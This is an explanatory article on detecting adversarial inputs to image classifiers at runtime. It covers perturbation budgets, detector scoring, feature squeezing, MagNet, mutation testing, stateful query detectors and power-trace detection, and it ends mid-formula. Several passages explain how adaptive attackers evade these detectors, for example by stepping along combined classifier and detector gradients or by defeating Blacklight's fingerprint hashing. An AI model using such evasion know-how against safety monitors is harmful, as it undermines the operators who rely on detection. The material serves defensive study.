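# Detecting adversarial inputs to deep neural networks at runtime

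## What is an adversarial input, and what does a runtime detector do?

A deep neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. A training procedure adjusts its parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, until the outputs are mostly right. Such networks read traffic signs for self-driving cars, screen uploaded pictures and match faces at entry gates. An attacker can often cause a wrong output by changing the input so slightly that a person sees no difference, and nobody has managed to remove this weakness. An adversarial input (much of the literature uses "adversarial example") is one that an attacker has chosen or altered to cause a wrong output. A runtime detector examines each input while the network is in use and flags those that look adversarial.

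Most work on detectors concerns image classifiers, which are also the easiest case to explain. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 small colour images, has ten classes, such as truck and airplane. Each image is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 classifier takes in 3,072 numbers and returns ten. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write the raw scores as Z(x). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's answer, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. Some class always has the highest probability, so a plain classifier returns a label for every input, however strange.

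In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made slightly altered copies of a photograph of a washing machine. They printed the original and the copies, then pointed a phone with an image-recognition app at the prints. The app labelled the original "washer" and mislabelled the altered copies.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on how much the attacker may change each colour value in an image. Digital images usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8/255. Under that budget, every colour value in the washer photograph may move by up to 8 steps, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The experiments in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and changes in this range are usually too small to see.

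Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why such small changes can flip a label by using a linear model, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. The attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative one by ε. Every change then increases the total, which grows by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With ε = 8/255 and, say, m = 0.05, the total grows by about 4.8 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 236 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The pixels change by the same amount in both images, but the photograph has more of them. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are linear enough for the same method to work.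 In one of their CIFAR-10 tests, it produced errors on 87% of inputs, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%, so low confidence is not a dependable sign of an attack.

### Measuring the size of a change

Write the altered input as x′ = x + δ, where δ is the list of changes, one per input value. The two usual ways to measure δ are

- the L∞ distance, ‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|), which is the largest change to any single value;
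- the L2 distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), which is ordinary straight-line distance, in n dimensions.

The 8/255 budget limits L∞ distance. For L2 distance, a common CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The two budgets allow different attacks. The L2 budget lets an attacker change a single colour value by half its range, which exceeds the L∞ budget. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget but gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A result for one distance therefore does not apply to the other without further argument.

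A budget is a convention that makes claims testable, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the defender choose the budget ε and announce it as a protection level, and they make no claim about attacks that exceed it. A visible block of noise stuck on a traffic sign, known as an adversarial patch, will usually exceed it.

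### From input to alarm

Zhang and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which the classifier is already in service and its owner cannot retrain it. For each input, which may be clean or adversarial, the detector computes a suspicion score and compares it with a fixed threshold. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system accepts the input and returns the classifier's label. If the score is above the threshold, the system returns no label, an outcome called rejection and written ⊥, and hands the case to a fallback, such as a human reviewer for a moderated picture, a second proof of identity at a face-recognition gate, or a safe stop for a car. Zhang and colleagues put the time available for this process at tens of milliseconds for driving and hundreds for moderation or log-in.

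A detector's score can come from many kinds of measurement. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts runtime monitors by whether they watch the network's inputs, internal activity or outputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, describes a detector that watches the internal activity of models that take both images and text. An auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder, breaks this activity into many separate features. The designers pick out the features most relevant to attacks, and the score is the average number of these that an image activates. They set the threshold using only clean images, for instance at the level that only 2% of a held-out clean set exceeds, because a defender cannot know what attacks will look like.

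A detector checks inputs but does not constrain the network's behaviour. Formal repair does that by changing the network or its outputs so that a stated safety property provably holds.

### Scoring a detector

At a given threshold, a detector has a true-positive rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and a false-positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since lowering the threshold raises both. Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier one, A²D, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. At an L2 budget of 0.1, A²D flagged 89.5% of the adversarial inputs and 11.2% of the clean ones, while their detector flagged all of the adversarial inputs and 3.6% of the clean ones. Their detector did better on both rates, but comparisons are often harder because one detector flags more of the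 adversarial inputs and also more of the clean ones.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly picked adversarial input scores above a randomly picked clean one, so it is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for perfect separation. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss every attack at a low false-positive rate. Suppose that 5% of clean images, perhaps the very dark ones, score higher than every adversarial input, and all other clean images score lower. The AUC is then 0.95, but a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of clean images catches no attacks. For this reason *NeuroTrace* (2026), which presents a detector based on a network's internal computation, also reports the true-positive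 rate at a 1% false-positive rate and the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate.

Definitions of an adversarial input differ between papers. Kurakin and colleagues include every image their attack produces, even those the network still classifies correctly, while Zhang and colleagues include only alterations that change the network's label. The same detector can therefore have different true-positive rates under the two definitions.

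None of these figures covers the whole system, because a missed attack does no harm if the classifier gets the input right anyway. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, treats classifier and detector as one function that returns either a label or ⊥. The system succeeds on an image x with true label y if two conditions hold:

1. it returns y for the clean image x;
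2. for every altered image x′ within distance ε of x, it returns either y or ⊥.

The robust accuracy with detection is the share of images that meet both conditions. (Tramèr uses the share that fail at least one, the "robust risk with detection".) If the detector wrongly rejects 5 of 100 clean images and the classifier mislabels another 4, 91 remain. If, for 31 of those, some alteration within the budget gets past the detector with a wrong label, then 60 images meet both conditions and the robust accuracy with detection is 60%.

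The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. Such a detector has a true-positive rate of 100% and never lets a wrong label through, but it is useless because the system never outputs a label. It scores zero by Tramèr's measure, because rejecting a clean image counts as an error. A system that never rejects is a plain classifier, and its score is the ordinary robust accuracy, which is the share of images that it labels correctly under every allowed change.

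The second condition is hard to check because it covers every alteration within a budget, and nobody can try them all. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper limit on the true figure, and a better attack can lower that limit. For example, the MeanSparse entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, scored 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard set of attacks and 73.10% under a different one.

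### What the attacker knows and can do

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, parameters included, and can therefore calculate which way to push each pixel. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual yardstick. It repeats one step:

x(next) = Π[ x(now) + α · sign(∇L) ]

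L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and ∇L gives the direction in which to change each input value to raise the loss. The attacker moves every value a small distance α in that direction, and Π then brings the result back within the budget if it is outside. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 out of 255 and steps of 2.

A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Because an input that fools one network often fools another, the attacker can train a substitute network, use full knowledge of it to craft adversarial inputs, and send those to the real target. The washing-machine demonstration worked without access to the app's model. However, attacks are weaker without that access. Mądry and colleagues ran the same seven-step attack on a network that they had trained to resist it. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the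 network itself and to 64.2% when it used a separately trained copy.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner distinguish an attacker who is unaware of any detector, one who knows the type of detector and how it was trained but does not have the trained detector, and one who also has its parameters. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of the detector to search for an input that the network gets wrong and that keeps the detector's score below the threshold. Adaptive attacks have broken many published detectors, so a true-positive rate is of little use unless we know whether it was measured against such attacks.

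### Two other ways to be wrong

Networks also make mistakes when there is no attacker. An ordinary mistake is a wrong answer on an unaltered input of the kind the network was trained for, such as labeling a clean photograph of a cat "dog". The highest accuracy that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for a CIFAR-10 classifier on clean images is 99.5%, so even that classifier mislabels one image in 200.

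An out-of-distribution input is unlike the training data, whether or not anyone meant harm. For example, a classifier trained only on handwritten digits will label an unaltered, neatly written letter K as some digit, possibly with high confidence, even though no digit is correct. By contrast, a set of MIT lecture notes gives an adversarial example in which a network labels a picture of a pig "airliner" after someone deliberately adds noise too faint to see. The picture still shows a pig, a class the network was trained on, and only the added noise causes the error.

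Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, distinguish two kinds of shift away from the training data. A new class changes what the input means, while an adversarial change alters the input's details without changing its meaning. The two can overlap, since an attacker may also alter a picture from a class missing from the training data. The term "adversarial" is also used loosely. Karunanayake and colleagues discuss the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016, in which the car's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and they call the trailer a "natural adversarial example". But no one had arranged that scene to fool the car, so it is better to treat it as a failure of perception.

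The distinction affects what a detector is useful for and how it is scored. Schotschneider and colleagues list only four of the 16 monitors in their table as catching adversarial inputs; most of the others look for unfamiliar ones. If a classifier is about to label a clean picture of a cat as a dog, flagging the picture helps the user, but the flag counts as a false positive because the picture is clean. The flag doesn't lower robust accuracy with detection, because the image would count as a failure either way.

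### Where detection came from

Researchers first showed in 2013 and 2014 that small, deliberate changes to an input could fool neural networks. They tried to build classifiers that would label the altered inputs correctly, but most early attempts failed. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2017 that researchers had recently turned to detecting these inputs instead, and counted ten detection schemes in seven papers from the preceding year or so. Detection seemed easier to many researchers because the system only had to recognize that a picture had been altered, not work out what it showed.

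The other line of work also continued in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on attacked images in place of clean ones, a method known as adversarial training. Their best CIFAR-10 network got 87.3% of clean images right and 45.8% under their strongest attack with pixel changes limited to 8/255. These figures have improved since, though slowly for such small images. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the same limit, Bunzel finds an average accuracy of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under attack. The top model on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reaches 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. People get about 90% of such attacked images right, and most of their errors are on images that the attack has changed so much that the old label no longer fits. The same study estimates that matching human accuracy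 with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

Robust training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The 98 models in Bunzel's average trail the best ordinary classifier by 12 percentage points on these images, and by about 7.6 points when he compares each with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged, and its drawback on clean inputs is false alarms.

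## What can a detector learn from outside the network?

The operator of a classifier cannot always see inside it. For example, a carmaker may license a vision model as a compiled program that returns only labels or probabilities. A detector can still use the network's inputs and outputs, as well as physical side effects such as the chip's power draw. These detectors are also useful to operators with full access, because most of the detectors don't need adversarial inputs for training.

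### Comparing an input with altered copies of itself

Adversarial changes are finely tuned, so a little rounding or blurring often undoes them. The same treatment usually has little effect on how a network classifies a clean photograph. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses this difference to detect adversarial inputs. Its detector makes simplified copies of each input, runs the classifier on the original and the copies, and flags the input if the outputs differ too much.

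One way to simplify an image is to reduce its colour depth. If v is a colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, keeping b bits per value gives

v′ = round(v × (2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

Rounding to 4 bits leaves 16 levels instead of the usual 256. On the 0-to-255 scale, every value from 111 to 127 becomes 119. If an attacker raises a red value from 120 to 126, the rounding erases the change, but raising it to 128 makes the change larger, because 128 rounds to the next level, 136.

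Colour reduction does little against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount. For those, Xu and colleagues used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window. If a 2 × 2 window holds the values 10, 12, 11 and 255, the two middle values are 11 and 12. The filter takes the larger, which removes the stray white pixel. A third method, non-local smoothing, searches a wider area for similar patches and averages them.

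The detector then compares two lists of probabilities, g(x) for the original and g(x′) for the simplified copy:

score = |g₁(x) − g₁(x′)| + … + |g_c(x) − g_c(x′)|

where c is the number of classes. The score is 0 if the lists are identical and 2 if the network is certain of a different class each time. With several simplified copies, the detector keeps the largest score. The table shows how this works for a classifier with three classes. All the numbers in it are invented.

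| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo of a cat | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| Same, fewer colours | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Same, smoothed | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Adversarial photo of a cat | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | |
| Same, fewer colours | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| Same, smoothed | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 1.52 |

The clean photo scores 0.40 and the adversarial one 1.52. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a set of clean images exceeded it. For CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, so the detector accepts the clean photo and flags the adversarial one.

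In 2017, Xu and colleagues tested their detector on eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. Among the images that fooled the classifier, the detector flagged 98% on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. The false-positive rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%. Detection rates varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of images from the attacks of Carlini and Wagner, then the most powerful available, but only 21% from the simple one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Xu and colleagues suspected that the detector missed so many of the one-step images because that method makes larger changes, which mild rounding and smoothing cannot remove.

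The CIFAR-10 threshold is also high enough that an adversarial image can pass even when smoothing lowers the probability of its wrong label by 0.5, which gives a score of 1.0. The threshold is that high because smoothing also changes the predictions for some clean images a lot. MNIST's handwritten digits are already nearly black and white, and a threshold of 0.0029 was enough for them.

Feature squeezing needs no training, and at runtime it adds one pass through the classifier for each simplified copy of the input. The CIFAR-10 version used three copies, so each input took four passes. Stronger attacks soon bypassed the method, as *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported.

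Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, used a trained network to make the altered copy. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. Meng trained it on clean images only, on the theory that it would reproduce new clean images well and adversarial ones badly. If ae(x) is the autoencoder's output, the first score is the reconstruction error:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

As with feature squeezing, clean images are enough to set the threshold. A very small perturbation may barely affect this error, so MagNet has a second score, which compares the classifier's probabilities for x with those for ae(x). Call the two lists P and Q and their average M. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

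JSD = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

and equals zero when the lists match. A classifier that is almost certain of the same label both times gives a divergence near zero, even if its raw scores moved a good deal. MagNet therefore divides the raw scores by a constant larger than 1 before turning them into probabilities, which spreads the probabilities out and makes such movements visible. If an input passes both tests, the classifier labels the autoencoder's copy instead of the original, in the hope that copying has removed any perturbation too small to detect.

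Xu and colleagues compared the two detectors at equal false-positive rates. On MNIST, at 0.4%, MagNet flagged 96% of successful attacks and feature squeezing 79%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.3%, MagNet flagged 50% and feature squeezing 62%. Varied colour photographs are probably harder for a small autoencoder to reproduce than digits are. Feature squeezing's detection rate on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the false-positive rate, since it had flagged 85% of attacks at 4.9%. MagNet takes more work to set up, because somebody has to train an autoencoder for each kind of data. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) soon described an attack that defeated MagNet more than 99% of the time.

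A later method, BEYOND, makes many altered copies and hands them to a second network. He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, chose a self-supervised network, which learns without labels to give similar internal descriptions to different versions of the same picture. They then added a layer that turns those descriptions into labels. For each input, the detector

1. makes 50 copies with changes such as rotation and altered colours;
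2. has the second network label the copies, and counts how many labels match the classifier's label for the original;
3. has the second network describe the original and each copy as a list of numbers, and counts how many copies have a description close to the original's;
4. flags the input if either count is too low.

Closeness here means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. He and colleagues used clean images to set both thresholds at a false-positive rate of 5%.

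He and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect a gap between clean and adversarial inputs. Suppose the perturbation shifts the second network's description of the image by a vector e, and a shift m remains after rotation or recolouring. If the network is close to linear around the image, the distance between the descriptions of the adversarial image and its altered copy is at least about ‖e‖ − ‖m‖. For a clean image the distance is close to zero, because the network learned to ignore such alterations. The argument works only if altering the image weakens the perturbation enough to make m clearly smaller than e, which they assume based on earlier experiments. It also requires a perturbation aimed at one network to disturb another. If the perturbation has no effect on the second network, that network will tend to label the copies correctly, and the label count should reveal the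 attack instead.

BEYOND runs 51 images through the second network for every input, in addition to the classifier's own pass. It also depends on the second network's accuracy. The one that He and colleagues used for ImageNet labelled 68% of clean images correctly, compared with 81% for the classifier. The two networks will often disagree about clean photographs, so the threshold for matching labels has to be lenient to keep false alarms at 5%.

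### Making small changes to the network

In 2019 Jingyi Wang and colleagues left the input alone and altered the classifier. Their method, model mutation testing, makes many copies of the network, called mutants, each with small random changes such as noise added to some of its parameters. An attack that makes the smallest change it can will usually leave the image just across the boundary between two classes. A mutant's boundaries lie in slightly different places, so the image often falls back on the other side and gets a different label. Clean images tend to lie further from a boundary. The score is the label change rate:

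κ(x) = (number of mutants that give x a different label) / (number of mutants tried)

The detector can stop running mutants on an input as soon as the evidence is clear enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutants change the label of a clean input 5% of the time and of an adversarial input 15% of the time. The detector keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. Each mutant that changes the label multiplies the ratio by 15/5, or 3, and each mutant that doesn't multiplies it by 85/95, or about 0.89. If the designer tolerates a 5% chance of error in either direction, the detector flags the input when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. The detector therefore flags an input if the first three mutants all change its label, but needs 27 mutants to accept an input whose label never changes.

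Clean inputs, which make up nearly all traffic in most services, can take longer to check than obvious attacks. The defender also has to store the mutated copies of the network or generate them again. Making them requires the network's parameters, so the method does not work on a model whose parameters are hidden, even though the detector itself uses only labels. Xu and colleagues describe a related 2017 method by Feinman and colleagues, who randomly switched off parts of the network, ran the same input many times and measured how much the answers disagreed. Both methods look for inputs on which small changes to the network change its answer. An attacker who accepts a somewhat larger perturbation can push the image well past the decision boundary, where such changes no longer flip the label.

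### Watching the sequence of queries

Many black-box attackers send a network thousands of slightly different versions of one image, using each output to choose the next version. Ordinary users rarely send so many near-copies. A stateful detector records past queries and flags new ones that closely resemble them, so it can raise an alarm long before the attacker finds an input that fools the network.

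Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed the first such detector in 2019. It used a network to reduce each query to a short list of numbers, then measured the distance to the nearest earlier queries. The comparisons were slow, so the detector cleared its record of queries after every alarm and relied on the service to ban the account. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that the 2019 detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries in attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. Attackers who continued after each alarm, for instance from a new account, succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack.

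Blacklight stores a compact fingerprint of each query and compares new queries with those from all accounts. For a CIFAR-10 image it

1. sorts each of the 3,072 colour values into bands 50 steps wide, which hides most small changes;
2. slides a window 20 values long through the image, one value at a time, to get 3,053 overlapping segments;
3. applies a hash function to each segment, which turns it into a number that nobody can feasibly work backwards from, and mixes in a secret random value (a salt) so that the attacker cannot compute the same numbers;
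4. keeps the top 50 hashes in numerical order as the fingerprint;
5. flags the query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one.

Changing one colour value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 segments. Two near-copies therefore share most of their 50 hashes, while unrelated images share hardly any.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight in 2020 with five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack before the attack had produced an adversarial input. It needed two to seven queries on average to detect four of the attacks, and 19 to 48 to detect the fifth, the Boundary attack, which starts from an image of the wrong class and moves towards the original in small steps. The false-positive rate was below 0.1%. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Rejecting queries also does less harm than banning accounts,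 because an honest user who is flagged by mistake loses one answer rather than access to the whole service.

That low false-positive rate was measured on collections of unrelated pictures. A fixed security camera sends one nearly identical frame after another, and a detector that looks only for similarity will treat them as an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, mixed the first 50 queries of several attacks with 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. With its default settings, Blacklight had an average false-positive rate of 31% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 42% for an ImageNet one. Most of the false alarms came from the stills. This fits the measured rates, since flagging every still and no other harmless image would give a rate of 29%. With settings tuned to avoid false alarms, Blacklight had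 none but caught only 67% of the attack queries for CIFAR-10 and 54% for ImageNet.

Lee and colleagues add a second stage that tracks how the classifier's outputs change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier outputs, so the probability of the original label tends to drift as the attack proceeds. In camera footage of an unchanging scene, that probability should fluctuate without a pattern. The first stage groups similar queries using fingerprints much like Blacklight's but with random rounding. The random rounding addresses a weakness that Lee and colleagues found in Blacklight. An attacker who alters one value in every stretch of 20 by about the width of a band can change nearly all the hashes while the picture stays much the same.

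Once a group has at least 15 queries, the second stage takes the class predicted for the first of them and lists the probability of that class for each query in order. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard test for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones:

Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + … + r_h²/(n − h)]

Here n is the number of queries, r_k is the correlation between the series and itself shifted by k places, and h is the largest shift tested. The detector flags the group if independent values would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing a Q at least as large as the one observed.

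On the mixed stream, this detector's average true-positive rate rounded to 100% for both classifiers. Its false-positive rate was zero for CIFAR-10 and 6% for ImageNet, where some unrelated pictures had similar backgrounds. Lee and colleagues had shuffled the camera stills in that stream, which would destroy any drift in the footage. They also ran a fairer test on 100 sequences of successive stills for each classifier. Their detector flagged none of these, while default Blacklight flagged all 100 in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test. The second stage could still flag footage as an attack if it changes steadily, for example as night falls.

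The extra stage makes the alarm slower. The new detector needed about 20 queries on average for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet, still far fewer than the tens of thousands the attacks needed to succeed. It also adds little overhead. On an ordinary processor, it took about 2 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query and 5 per ImageNet query, and its records took up roughly 25 megabytes at most.

If a stateful detector keeps a separate record for each account, an attacker with many accounts can defeat it by spreading queries across them. This doesn't work against a detector that pools all queries, as Blacklight does. Pooling is possible only if all queries pass through the same service. If the model runs on customers' phones, an attacker can experiment on one phone and send the finished image to another.

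Storage is a second limit. Li and colleagues estimate that a million Blacklight fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and they suggest clearing the record every day or two. An attacker can stop after each rejection and resume once the record is empty. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the fastest attack that did this needed an average of 1,092 resets, or three years at one reset a day. If a busy service had to clear its record every hour, the same attack would take about six weeks. Lee and colleagues' detector saves memory by dropping the groups that have gone longest without a new query, which might also help a patient attacker.

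The most serious limit is that some attackers need very few queries. Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by removing queries from the records of existing ones. With 50 queries left, Blacklight still detected at least 89% of attacks of every type. With ten left, it detected 48% of Boundary attacks and 31% of another type that uses only the network's output labels. An attacker who builds the adversarial input on a substitute network may send the target only one query, so a stateful detector has nothing to compare it with. Li and colleagues recommend adversarial training against such attacks, with Blacklight as an addition.

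### Measuring the hardware

A chip draws slightly more or less current depending on the numbers it is processing. Adversarial inputs produce unusual patterns of activity inside a network, so they may also be detectable from the current the chip draws. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) tested this idea on two microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors found in appliances and sensors. They placed a 10-ohm resistor in the supply line and recorded the voltage across it while the chip ran a small neural network.

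Before use, AdvScan has to learn what clean inputs look like. For each class, Paul and Zuzak recorded the power traces of about 100 clean inputs and kept only a narrow band around 26.25 megahertz, where the chip's computation showed up most clearly. They picked one trace at random as the template for the class, then calculated the average, S̄, and standard deviation, s, of the other traces' correlations with it.

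In use, the detector records one trace for each input, filters it in the same way and finds its correlation, S, with the template for whatever class the network has predicted. It then applies a t-test, which for a single trace comes down to

t = (S − S̄) / s

The detector flags the input if a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. With 100 clean traces, the gap must be about 4.7 standard deviations. The method doesn't need the network's parameters or any adversarial inputs, and it only has to record the final layer, where the difference was greatest.

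Paul and Zuzak ran 318,400 tests on networks that classify digits, small colour images and spoken commands, with adversarial inputs from three well-known attacks. AdvScan missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms. The total combines clean and adversarial inputs, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the true false-positive rate. The check added about 1.6 milliseconds to an inference that took just under 1 millisecond. The device can hold back its answer until the check finishes, or answer at once and raise an alarm afterwards. Sending the trace to a second chip for analysis took longer in total, from 13 milliseconds over a fast connection to 871 over a slow one.

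Detectors that read physical signals existed before AdvScan. Paul and Zuzak list EMShepherd (2023), which picks up electromagnetic emissions, and AdvHunter (2024), which reads a processor's counts of its internal events. They report an accuracy of over 90% and a delay of 169 milliseconds for EMShepherd, and an accuracy of 98.7% for AdvHunter. The three systems ran on different hardware and were tested differently, so these figures cannot be used to rank them.

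AdvScan's results are very good, but the attackers in the tests did little to avoid detection. In one experiment, the attacker knew the detector's threshold and kept shrinking the perturbation until the alarm stopped. By then, the network's answer was correct again in all 500 runs of each attack. The attacker did not search for a perturbation that causes a wrong answer and also produces a power trace typical of the wrong class, which would be a much harder test. The experiment also suggests that the power trace depends more on the network's wrong answer than on the perturbation. If so, AdvScan may also raise an alarm when the network misclassifies a clean input.

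The method also has practical obstacles. In the experiments, a signal from the chip marked when the final layer was running. A sealed commercial program would not provide this signal, so the detector would have to find the right part of the power trace by its shape. The owner has to record new templates whenever the model or hardware changes, and as the device ages. The method may also be hard to use outside small devices, because large servers often process many inputs at once, which would mix the inputs' power traces.

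## What can a detector learn from the network's internal activity?

An operator who has the network's parameters can read its internal activity directly, without a resistor in the supply line. A deep network processes an image in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by learned weights and adds up the results. Most networks then replace negative totals with zero, a step called ReLU. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the layers,

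z₁ = f₁(x), z₂ = f₂(z₁), …, z_L = f_L(z_{L−1})

and a last step turns z_L into one score per class. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and later ones to shapes and whole objects. The network has to compute all these numbers anyway, so a detector can read them at almost no extra cost.

### Why an attack may leave traces

A successful attack moves an input across a class boundary, possibly in an unusual direction. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) take up an explanation that Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016. Real photographs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A network may learn a boundary that lies close to this sheet and almost parallel to it, so a short step off the sheet can cross it.

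Suppose two numbers, h and v, describe every image. Cats have h near −5 and dogs have h near 5, while v stays within 0.1 of zero for both. A network that outputs "dog" whenever h + 20v is above zero classifies every clean image correctly. To make the network label a cat as a dog, an attacker could raise h by about 5 or raise v to just above 0.25. The change to v is much smaller, but it takes v to more than twice its normal maximum, so a detector that monitors v would flag the image.

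A small detector can learn such directions only if they are similar from one image to the next. Metzen and colleagues point out that an attacker who could choose at random among many different perturbations would be harder to catch.

Activations in different layers may also match different classes. An adversarial photo of a cat still has the edges and fur of a cat, so its early activations may be close to those of the original photo, while its last ones look like those of a dog.

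### Training a classifier on the activations

The most direct method is to train a second network to recognize the activations that adversarial inputs produce. Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to one layer of a trained CIFAR-10 classifier. They made an adversarial copy of each of 45,000 training images, then trained the small network to tell the copies from the originals while leaving the classifier unchanged.

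The test set had equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for those that pushed it below 10%. People couldn't see the perturbations, some of which changed each colour value by only 1 step out of 255. However, 90% accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because the detector would flag one clean image in ten if its errors fell evenly on both kinds of image.

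The best place to attach the detector depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best for the one-step method and its repeated version. The last position worked best for DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest class boundary is and takes the shortest route across it.

A detector's accuracy depended on which attack it was trained on and how large the training perturbations were. Detectors trained on small perturbations also caught larger ones from the same attack, but those trained on large perturbations missed many small ones. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on the one-step method was right only 61% of the time against one version of DeepFool, while detectors trained on DeepFool were right 81% to 91% of the time on every attack. On CIFAR-10, however, the DeepFool-trained detectors did poorly against other attacks. Training on the strongest attack therefore doesn't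 ensure that a detector will catch the others.

Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the detector's parameters. Each step of this attack combines two directions:

x(next) = Clip[ x(now) + α · ( (1 − σ) · sign(∇L_class) + σ · sign(∇L_det) ) ]

L_class measures the classifier's error and L_det measures the detector's. σ sets the balance between them, and Clip keeps the result within the budget. With a budget of only 1/255 and σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the attack kept the classifier's accuracy below 30% and the detector did little better than guessing. Training the detector against new attacks of this kind raised its accuracy above 70% for every value of σ, which is still far too low for a service that handles mostly clean images.

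### Measuring distance from clean data

A detector can instead learn what clean activations look like and measure how far each new input departs from them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, take the activations z of a layer for all the training images and calculate an average, μ_c, for each class c. They also calculate a single covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies within a class and which activations rise and fall together. The distance from an input to a class is

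d²(z, c) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The suspicion score is the distance to the closest class, which is usually, but not always, the class that the network predicts.

Dividing by the covariance makes a departure count for more if clean data rarely vary in that direction. Take a layer with just two activations, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so that they normally rise together. If an input differs from the class average by a in the first activation and b in the second, the formula becomes

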